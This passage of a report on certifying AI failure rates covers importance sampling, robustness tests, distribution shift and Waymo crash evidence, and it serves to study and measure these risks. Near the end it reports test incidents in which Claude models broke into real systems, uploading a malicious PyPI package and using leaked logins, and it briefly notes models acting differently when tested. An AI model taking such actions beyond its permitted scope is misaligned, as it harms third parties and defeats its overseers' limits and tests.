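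They trace the errors to several causes, which can bias the forecast in opposite directions. The method treats the highest of *m* scores as a one-in-*m* event, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average rarer than that, which tends to make the forecast too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low. A curved tail can bias the forecast either way. If the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of query, the forecast tends to be too low.

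The last problem can occur even when testing and use have the same distribution. Suppose the model fails half the time on a kind of query that makes up one in 5,000. A test set of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of these. In that case, its ten highest scores describe only the other kinds, and the fitted line does not account for the roughly 20 such queries expected in 100,000.

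Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model to make its highest scores follow the line more closely. In an artificial task where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, and suggest also checking the model with measurements not used in training.

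Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in deployment, and they didn't study distribution shift. This assumption is least plausible for the misuse they were forecasting, because attackers adapt their queries to the model.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Measuring a very low elicitation probability by repetition takes many samples. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing from a source in which failures are common, then correcting the estimate for the change of source. It works like the stratified sampling described earlier, except that each outcome gets its own weight.

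Suppose the clinic adds an assistant that writes replies, and a parent asks how to bring down a baby's fever. One reply in 10,000 is dangerous because it gives the wrong dose or says to wait when the baby needs a doctor. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 ordinary replies include no dangerous ones, so the tester instead draws 1,000 replies from an altered copy of the model that gives dangerous replies half the time.

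| Reply | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Expected number | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99.99% | 50% | not needed | 500 | 0 |
| Wrong dose | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 400 | 0.008% |
| Wrongly says to wait | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 100 | 0.002% |

Each reply's weight is its original probability divided by its altered probability. Adding the weights of the 500 dangerous replies and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate, 0.01%.

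In practice every reply is a different text, and the tester calculates a weight for each. If *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to text *y*, and *h*(*y*) is 1 for a harmful text and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* samples is

(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*y*) × *P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)

Angell and colleagues applied this to their harmful requests. For each model, they used access to its weights to make an altered version that gave harmful answers more often but otherwise stayed close to the original. The results generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 answers per request, but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

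The comparison left out every request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. That was about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and more than four-fifths for Olmo-3-7B. The evidence that the method is accurate therefore comes from failures common enough to appear in ordinary sampling. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated the probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling.

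A precise estimate for one wording of a request may also be a poor predictor for another wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, keeping roughly the same meaning. For one request, the estimated probability that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer was 1 in 5,000 with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording.

They then used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. Predicting the risk of requests that nobody has tested in any form would be harder.

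Liu and colleagues retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and got errors of 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of request. The harmful answers weren't very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so plain sampling of the same size would typically give errors of about 19%, 16% and 62%. In two of the categories, the altered model gave harmful answers less often than the original did. The retest is therefore a poor guide to how well the method can work, but it does show that a badly chosen altered model can make estimates less accurate than plain sampling.

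### Failures the altered model rarely produces

Reweighting gives the right answer on average only if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. Even then, the estimate from a single set of samples may be badly wrong. Suppose the altered model in the fever example wrongly says to wait half the time but gives a wrong dose only once in 100,000 replies. A test of 1,000 replies will then usually contain no wrong doses, and the estimate will be about 0.002%, a fifth of the true figure. In about one test in 100, a wrong dose will turn up with a weight of 8, raising the estimate to about 0.8%, 80 times the true figure. The estimates are correct on average, but a certifier who runs one test will probably get a stable estimate that is far too low.

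The weights don't reliably show this, because the large ones belong to replies that never appeared. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) built altered models in a different way and estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small language models. Independent reference values were available for all the events. The method was far more efficient than plain sampling for the rarest events in the simplest tests. Yang and colleagues still warn that the weights observed while preparing the altered model "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

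The same problem arises when someone later widens the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues used Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produced toxic text, and the estimate was within about 3% of the reference value. When they lowered the threshold for "toxic" and reused the same samples, the new estimate was 58% too low, because the altered model had mainly produced texts that met the original, stricter definition.

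Liu and colleagues' alternative samples only from the original model, so it doesn't require building an altered one. It pauses the model partway through its answers, copies the unfinished ones that look likely to turn harmful and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep their total the same. Its errors were 14%, 16% and 26% for the three categories of harmful request, and mostly below 3% for the widened definition of toxicity. A small sample can still miss a kind of failure that gives no early sign.

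Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that methods that search for inputs that trigger a failure often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest failures. They also point out that overestimates and underestimates have different consequences. A method that tends to overestimate may be a reasonable choice for an audit of catastrophic risks, but may not be for one that has to avoid false alarms.

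These results are estimates because neither the fitted line nor the reweighted average gives an upper bound on the risk it may have missed. A certifier can reasonably withhold a certificate over a high estimate after checking the harmful answers behind it. A low estimate is weaker evidence, since it could mean either that failures are rare or that the method missed them.

### Cars and drones

Engineers use importance sampling for physical systems as well, usually in simulation. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains how the company, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, wants to test drones, robots and autonomous vessels. The tester searches for conditions where failures seem likely, tests those conditions more heavily, and then reweights the results to get an upper limit on the failure rate in normal operation.

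*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of a car that must brake in time when the car ahead brakes. A simplified model had marked certain combinations of speed and distance as safe, on the assumption of hard braking. Under gentler braking, about 0.85% of those combinations led to a crash, nearly all of them close to the edge of the supposedly safe region. Running ten times as many tests brought the upper limit about ten times closer to the true crash rate with targeted sampling, but only about three times closer with ordinary sampling.

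The gain was smaller for a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. Its true failure rate was about 1.37%. After a million simulated flights, targeted sampling gave an upper limit of 1.38% and ordinary sampling gave 1.43%. The search had missed some of the conditions in which the drone failed.

The limit was still valid because Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of the flights from the suspected failure region and the other 85% from normal operation. Every possible flight therefore had at least 85% of its normal chance of selection, so no weight could exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18. This ruled out a failure with a weight of 8, as in the fever example.

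This is a real confidence bound, unlike the estimates for language models, but DNV stresses that it holds only if the simulator resembles the real system closely enough and the assumed mix of operating conditions is right. The bound is also weak when testing produces no failures. If none occur in *n* tests, Dietrich and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of about 10/*n* at 95% confidence, more than three times the 3/*n* from ordinary random testing.

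## What robustness testing can and cannot show

Every method described so far needs someone to judge whether the system's behaviour was right. At the clinic, this takes a clinician about a minute per message. A robustness test uses each judgement more than once. The tester takes a situation with a known correct answer, changes it in a way that shouldn't affect that answer, and checks whether the system still gets it right. If a clinician has called "I've had chest pain since this morning" urgent, then "my chest has been hurting since I got up" should be urgent too, so the tester can use the second message without asking the clinician again.

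Other tests make a change that should alter the answer in a known way. For example, changing "chest pain" to "no chest pain" may turn an urgent message into a routine one. These tests catch models that ignore what they read, such as the constant classifier described earlier. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) rule out such models in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* by counting only labels that stay correct.

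The extra tests are easy to produce, but like several messages from one patient, they aren't independent. If the certifier rewords each of the 200 urgent messages in the sample 50 times and the system passes all 10,000 tests, that may be no stronger evidence than passing 200 independent tests.

### Who chooses the change

| Kind of test | Source of the changes | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
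| Random changes | Chance, within set limits | Typing errors in random places |
| Deliberate stress | A tester who picks hard conditions | Messages cut off halfway |
| Unfamiliar data | A source the developer didn't use | Messages from a clinic in another region |
| Opponent | Someone who looks for failures and learns from each attempt | A patient who rewrites a routine request until the model marks it urgent |

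Testing with random changes can give a realistic failure rate if the changes occur about as often in the test as in use. A stress test deliberately makes hard conditions more common, so its failure rate will usually be higher than the rate in use.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argued that the neural networks of the time failed far more often than is acceptable in safety-critical systems, even on familiar data, and that their performance fell gradually as the data became less familiar. By this argument, they did not clearly fit either half of the common description of AI as brittle, which is that it works well within certain limits and breaks as soon as it leaves them. When performance declines gradually, a tester learns more from several data sets of increasing unfamiliarity than from one.

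### Average and worst case

Suppose the model misses 100 of the 10,000 reworded messages. Its average robustness is then 99%. Its worst-case robustness is the share of the 200 original messages that the model gets right in every wording tried. Worst-case robustness is also 99% if the 100 misses are all the rewordings of two messages, but it is 50% if they fall on 100 different messages.

Most patients write once, in their own words, so the average is closer to what the clinic will see, if the rewordings resemble what patients write. The worst case matters more if someone can keep trying. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) prefer an average for fields such as aviation, where a widely used system will probably encounter many more random disturbances than malicious ones. But an average can hide a category in which the system fails more often. When Levy and Katz made small random changes to pictures,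 the estimated chance of a confident error was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks.

A worst-case figure also depends on how many changes the tester tried. If every new wording had an independent 1% chance of causing a miss, 61% of messages would go through 50 rewordings without a miss, but fewer than 1% would go through 500. Anyone who reports a worst-case result from testing should therefore include the number of attempts. Only a proof of the kind used for certified robustness covers every change within a limit.

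### Wording, repetition and faults

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) tested how small changes in text affected two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. The models classified sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with others that a standard method rated as similar, the models kept the right classification 97.2% and 96.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced single letters instead, the figures were 94.6% and 93.8%.

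Automatic rewording can change a sentence's meaning. The methods that choose replacement words often rate opposites as similar, because people use them in similar sentences. A test that replaced "mild" with "severe" might count it as a failure when the system correctly changed its label.

BERT is tiny by current standards, but larger models are also sensitive to wording. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Stanovsky and colleagues on how leading language models respond to harmful requests. Minor formatting changes that didn't affect the meaning made the models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20%.

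In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They used 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times unchanged and with five rewordings. In further runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20% or changed the format of the data the tools returned.

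Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused many of them more trouble. The effect varied widely between models, and the newest models generally did somewhat better. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents can recover from a real technical fault but still do worse when the instructions are paraphrased.

Their robustness score is the success rate after the change divided by the success rate before it, capped at 1. The score compares totals, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose the clinic's model gets 180 of 200 messages right both before and after rewording, but misses a different 20 each time. Its score would be 1, even though rewording changed the result for 40 messages.

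To measure consistency over repeated runs, Rabanser and colleagues give each task a score of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside the success rate. All the models showed modest consistency at best, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in every model that allowed it. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding differences and server load. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

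Consistency matters because two agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with. One agent might always complete the same 90% of tasks, while the other has a 90% chance of completing any task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 90% of tasks, and the second on only 59%. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent.

It would also help if an agent stated lower confidence when it was about to fail, since a person could then check those cases. Newer models had generally become better at this on the customer-service tasks, but they had not noticeably improved on the general-assistant tasks, where some of the most recent were worse.

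Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their tests can reveal common failures, but a system that passed all 26 customer-service tasks could still have a failure rate of about 11%.

### Adding up the cells

A robustness test covers the neighbourhood of one situation, but a certifier usually wants an error rate for the whole operating domain. Dong and colleagues get from robustness tests to that error rate in four steps.

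1. Divide the domain into cells so small that every situation in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate from past data what share of use falls in each cell, which gives the operational profile.
3. Try random situations from each cell and estimate the probability of failure there.
4. Multiply each cell's failure probability by its share of use, and add up the results.

With three very large cells for the clinic's 20,000 urgent messages, the calculation might look like this:

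| Cell | Urgent messages a year | Estimated miss rate | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 12,000 | 0.5% | 60 |
| Breathing trouble | 7,900 | 1% | 79 |
| Complaints with no collected examples | 100 | Unknown | 0 to 100 |

The total is between 139 and 239 misses, depending on what the certifier assumes about the last cell.

For a cell with no labelled examples, Dong and colleagues run the model on random situations from the cell and treat its most common answer as correct. This assumes that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. If the model is wrong throughout a cell, its wrong answer is treated as correct and the cell counts as flawless. They are more cautious about cells that contain examples with conflicting labels, and count those cells as certain failures.

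Their own results suggest that the voting rule can matter a great deal. They tried the method on three artificial data sets, in which a model has to classify points in a square:

| Data set | Errors on an ordinary test set | Error rate from the cell method |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues explain the lower figures by saying that the models are robust. But they also assume that their data follow the operational profile. If the test points also follow it, both columns estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. The gap is widest for the sparse data, where more cells have no examples, as one would expect if the model's own predictions were used as the correct labels. For that data set, the method gives a 97.5% upper confidence bound of 0.83%, about a tenth of the error rate on the test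 set. The bound allows for some uncertainty in the estimates but not for wrong labels.

An earlier version of the method is a safer alternative. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) suggest testing the most-used cells until they cover, say, 99% of use, and then assuming that the system always fails in the rest. The drawback is that the estimated error rate can never be lower than 1%, however well the system does in the tested cells.

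Photographs have too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues test the neighbourhoods of a random sample of the pictures they have collected. They never test anything far from a collected picture, but the method can still reveal weaknesses that an ordinary test misses. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with small colour photographs, the classifier got 8.5% of the ordinary test pictures wrong, but its estimated error rate rose to 23.4% when slightly altered pictures were included. For handwritten digits, the estimate was 10.7% when all tested cells counted equally and 3.7% when each cell was weighted by how often its inputs occur in use.

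The error rate also depends on more than robustness. Dong and colleagues trained a small ground vehicle's sign detector to resist altered pictures, and its average precision on ordinary test pictures fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such training can make a system less reliable overall.

The clinic would struggle with the first step because the method assumes that situations with different correct answers are well separated. That seems to hold for common collections of pictures, but in text, adding the word "no" can reverse the correct answer. The clinic would therefore have to define cells by meaning, and someone would have to check that each cell had only one correct answer.

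### Levy and Perl's certificate

Levy and Perl want to make robustness testing part of AI regulation. In the first stage of their proposal, an authority publicly sets the permitted failure probability and the range of changes the system must withstand. They compare this to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents a society implicitly accepts in return for mobility. In the second stage, a tool called RoMA estimates whether the system meets the target. RoMA needs only the system's outputs, including the confidence score a classifier gives to each possible label.

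1. Start from one input and make many random changes to it, all within the permitted range.
2. For each altered input, record the highest confidence that the classifier gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and use the bell curve to estimate how often a score would exceed a chosen threshold.

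Levy and Katz, who introduced the tool, illustrate it with 10,000 altered copies of one picture. The scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of altered copies should score above it, which gives a robustness score of about 96%.

The 96% figure counts an error only if the classifier's confidence is above 0.6, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. All the confidence scores for a picture add up to 1, so a wrong label with a score above 0.5 must be the classifier's first choice. With a mean of 0.499, this happened for about half the copies. The clinic could use such a figure only if a nurse looked at every message the model was unsure about.

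*gRoMA* (2023) extends the tool to a whole category, such as pictures of pedestrians, by averaging the scores of many inputs. Levy and Perl describe it as using only inputs that the classifier gets right before they are altered. If a system overlooks 1% of pedestrians in unaltered pictures, the score leaves out those failures, and a certifier would have to add them separately.

### Accurate to within one per cent

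Levy and Perl support the tool's accuracy by citing Levy and colleagues, who compared RoMA with an exact method. That method repeatedly splits the range of inputs until it has determined how the network behaves in every part. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact answers.

The true failure rates of those networks ranged from 10.6% to 95%, so the comparison didn't test rare failures. RoMA underestimated the rate for four of the six. For the network that failed least often, it estimated 9.6% when the true rate was 10.6%. The researchers also tried five of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, but the exact method didn't finish within 24 hours on any of them. RoMA took at most 16 minutes and estimated failure rates between 0.8% and 2.8%, but there were no exact rates to check these against.

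An error of one percentage point in an estimated failure rate hardly matters when half of all inputs fail. It matters much more in the example Levy and Perl use to illustrate their proposal, an automatic braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours, because one percentage point is ten million times one in a billion.

The tool can estimate failures that did not appear in its tests only by assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Levy and Katz found that, before the transformation, the scores did so for fewer than 13% of 10,000 pictures. After it, the tool gave results for 82% to 90% of the pictures, depending on the experiment. With typing errors in text, the scores weren't normally distributed even after the transformation.

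Passing the normality check isn't enough to establish that failures are very rare either. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion failure rate puts the failure threshold six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 scores will usually be only a little over three standard deviations above it, so the sample has no data for the rest of the distance. Suppose one altered input in 100,000 falls into a small pocket where the network always fails. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing the pocket. The sampled scores could then fit a bell curve, and the tool could report one failure in a billion when the true rate was 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that such a pocket could lead the tool to certify an unsafe system.

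They also propose a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. To keep the error below *t* with 99% confidence, it requires a sample of

*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²)

A margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 inputs. A margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, while ordinary testing requires 4.6 × 10⁹ if it finds no failures. The margin also covers only the error from the choice of inputs, so if the bell curve gives a wrong score for each input, the average will be wrong too.

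The units also need converting, because RoMA estimates failures per altered picture and the braking target is per hour. Lohn calculated that a system reading ten images a second would have to get 99.999997% of them right to average one error in 1,000 hours. One error in a billion hours would require an error rate per image a million times lower. A real braking system should be able to tolerate a single misread image, but then the certifier needs to know how often it misreads several in a row. Levy and Perl's case study doesn't settle these questions, because it sets out a procedure for glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise but reports no measured failure rate.

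When the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of changes until they are, and stating what the certificate leaves out. This is honest, but a driver may still encounter the excluded kinds of glare.

The first stage of the proposal requires someone to decide publicly how many failures are acceptable. This stage doesn't depend on RoMA, and an authority could combine it with any valid method of measurement. RoMA looks useful for comparing models or finding weak categories when failures are fairly common, but it doesn't support claims about failure rates as low as one in a billion.

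### Opponents who adapt

RoMA excludes malicious attacks by design, as do Rabanser and colleagues' tests. Many developers test their models against attacks, often with a fixed list of prompts.

Suppose a model resists all 1,000 attempts on such a list. The certifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of future attempts would succeed, but only if those attempts were random draws from the same source. Opponents instead drop what fails, vary what nearly works and reuse what succeeds. If one possible wording in a million gets through, a program that tries a million random wordings has a 63% chance of finding one, and the opponent can then use it every time. At the clinic, a patient who found a phrase that always gets a routine request marked urgent might share it with hundreds of others.

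Feedback makes the search much faster. The six-digit combination lock described earlier can take a million attempts to open, but if it clicked at each correct digit, 60 would be enough. An opponent gets similar feedback when a model shows its confidence, or when its answers get gradually closer to what the opponent wants.

A fixed list also becomes less informative once the developer knows it, because a filter that blocked only those 1,000 prompts would pass the test perfectly.

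There is good evidence that this happens in practice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers. They defeated six completely and one partly, using attacks adapted to the defences.

A certifier can hire testers to attack the model and let them adapt their attacks to it. Each tester's whole session then counts as one trial. If 20 testers work separately and none of them succeeds, the certifier can be 95% confident that a similar tester, with the same time and access, would have at most a 14% chance of success. This bound doesn't cover an attacker with more skill, more time or a better model to help with the search. The operator can make the bound more relevant by limiting how many attempts each user gets.

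### Reading a pass or a failure

A pass shows that the system handled the changes the tester tried, at the strength and in the number tried. If the clinic's model gets every reworded message right, the certifier has good evidence that ordinary paraphrases of those 200 messages don't cause errors. The test gives much less evidence about complaints that weren't among the 200, or about messages that differ in some other way, such as being ten times as long.

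A failure shows that the system has a defect, provided the change to the input did not alter the correct answer. To find out how much the defect matters, the certifier also needs to know how often such inputs occur in practice. Suppose the model misses 10% of urgent messages when the tester puts them entirely in capitals. If one urgent message in 500 arrives that way, the clinic receives 40 such messages a year and the model misses about four of them. If one in ten does, the model misses about 200 a year.

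The clinic can count messages in capitals by searching last year's records, without asking a clinician to read any. An odd phrase that a tester found after a long search may not appear in the records at all. If so, it probably causes few misses now, but the clinic should still fix the problem if patients could learn the phrase from one another.

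## Why a certified error rate can fail to hold in use

The clinic's upper limit of 0.03%, from 10,000 random messages without a miss, applies only to last year's mix of messages and to the model that labelled them. By next winter there may be a new infection, patients may write differently because they know a program reads their messages first, and the developer may have updated the model. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

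### How much a small shift can matter

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations sampled in testing and those met in use. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in testing and *q*(*x*) its probability in use. The total variation distance between the two is

*d* = ½ Σ |*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)|

*d* is the smallest share of situations you would have to replace to turn one mix into the other. If 1% of the clinic's messages are now about something that never came up before, and the other 99% have the old mix, *d* is 1%.

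If the model hasn't changed, it still fails on situation *x* with the same probability *f*(*x*), so

rate in use − rate in testing = Σ (*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)) × *f*(*x*)

Situations that have become rarer can only lower this sum. Each situation that has become more common adds at most *q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*), because *f*(*x*) is never above 1, and these increases add up to *d*. Therefore

rate in use ≤ rate in testing + *d*

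With a 1% shift, the clinic's limit rises from 300 misses per million messages to 10,300, of which 10,000 is the allowance for the shift. The true rate would get that high only if all 10,000 new messages were urgent and the model missed every one. A new infection could come close if it began with a symptom the model had learned to treat as trivial.

Most shifts do less damage. In the earlier breakdown of the clinic's year, vaguely described urgent messages made up 0.2% of the total, and the model missed 10.5% of them. If their share grew to 1.2% and the share of routine messages fell by the same amount, misses would rise from 300 to 1,350 per million messages. If 1% of messages instead changed from one routine topic to another, the distance *d* would be the same, but there would be no extra misses.

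If every situation that arises in use was also possible in testing, and none has become more than *k* times as common, the error rate can be at most *k* times as high, which is a tighter limit. For example, if no kind of message became more than twice as common in winter, the error rate could rise to at most 0.06%, double the certified 0.03%, whatever the value of *d*. This limit doesn't help with a new infection, because messages about it had zero probability in testing and no finite *k* can cover the increase.

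It is also hard to show that a shift is small. If the certifier compares exact wordings, even two samples from the same week will look completely different. Grouping messages into broad categories avoids this but can hide real differences. If patients start describing chest pain in three words instead of thirty, and the categories ignore length, the measured shift will be zero.

The system itself may cause such a shift. Once patients know that a program sorts their messages, some may write in keywords, as they would for a search engine, and others may learn which words get a quick reply.

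### The evidence from driverless cars

Cars provide the best public evidence on error rates in use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone.

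A decade later, one fleet has nearly reached the lower figure by carrying passengers. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | 95% range |
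|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The ranges follow from the counts if the human figures are exact, which they aren't.)

Waymo's researchers calculated the figures for human drivers from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the places where Waymo's cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also corrected for unreported crashes by assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%. They made no such correction for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human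 drivers look a little better than they are. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, had earlier compared crash rates using data from 56.7 million miles.

This is Waymo's analysis of its own cars, and the comparison with human driving is imperfect. The researchers could not fully adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human average also includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so beating it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as an alert person.

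An independent study reached a similar but more modest result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, analysed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard Waymo had 64 crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all such crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. The institute criticised the federal reporting system for requiring companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

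Together, the two analyses make a strong case that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in these cities. For serious injuries, the evidence is good overall but limited in some cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Austin and Atlanta because its cars had no serious-injury crashes there. A fleet crashing at the human rate over the same distance would still have had about a 7% chance of having none in Austin and a 29% chance in Atlanta.

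Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, which is still too few to say much about deaths. Even if none of its crashes had killed anyone, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the 2016 average for all US drivers. The limit would be 1.7 with one fatal crash and 2.3 with two. Waymo's tables count deaths together with serious injuries, and the company advises against using national averages as a benchmark because crash rates vary so much from place to place. If its cars' death rate were also 94% below the national average, measuring it to within 20% would take nearly 150 billion miles.

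An error rate certified in one city may not hold in another, because crash rates vary between places. Human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have 0.57 in Phoenix and 0.93 in Atlanta. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers also depends on the type of crash. Its cars had 13 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 340. They had 73 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 139. In a city with more front-to-rear crashes and fewer at intersections, the overall reduction would be smaller even if the cars drove the same way.

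The record also covers several years, during which Waymo has changed its software. The pooled rate is therefore an average over different versions of the system, and the newest version has driven only a fraction of the miles.

### One storm, many cars

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed, but that there were no reports of injuries. In November, a storm flooded streets in the same city. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not handle the water and caused traffic jams, and that the company suspended its service.

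A stranded car isn't a crash, so events like these don't appear in the crash rates. Even a rate that counted stranded cars wouldn't show how many got stuck at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 is stuck for one hour in every 1,000 on average. If the cars get stuck independently, there will usually be none, one or two stuck at any time, and an hour with ten or more stuck will come about once every 1,000 years. If they all get stuck at once for the same reason, the average rate will be the same, but the whole fleet will block the streets for about nine hours a year.

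Human drivers also get stuck in floods, but they react differently from one another, and some turn round. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions. The clinic's model poses the same risk if 500 clinics use it. If it misses a new infection, the mistake affects all 500 on the same day, whereas a nurse's mistake affects one clinic and a colleague may notice it.

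Shared causes also make a given number of miles weaker evidence. A thousand cars in one storm are closer to one test of how the software handles a storm than to a thousand tests. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, so its hundreds of millions of miles include only a handful of Independence Day evenings. To estimate how often the fleet will fail together, a certifier has to count storms, festivals and power cuts instead of miles, and there may be very few of each.

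### A test without walls

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test the model had to find a secret on a target machine. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

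The testers had wrongly assumed that the exercise was isolated from the real world. Anthropic first thought the models had simply believed what they were told. After further analysis, it concluded that they had discounted plain evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It admits that its pre-release tests had not anticipated this. None had both given mixed signals about whether the setting was real and lacked a solution within the permitted area. In terms of the inequality, the situation had zero probability in testing, so the test results put no limit on what the models would do in it.

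The incidents also show that a low average error rate can hide a high rate in particular situations. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, and seven in 481 million is a tiny rate. But fewer than 2% of those transcripts contained enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

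Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are running. All four incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, so they neither contradict nor confirm this. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in use is still an open research problem.

### When a model recognises the test

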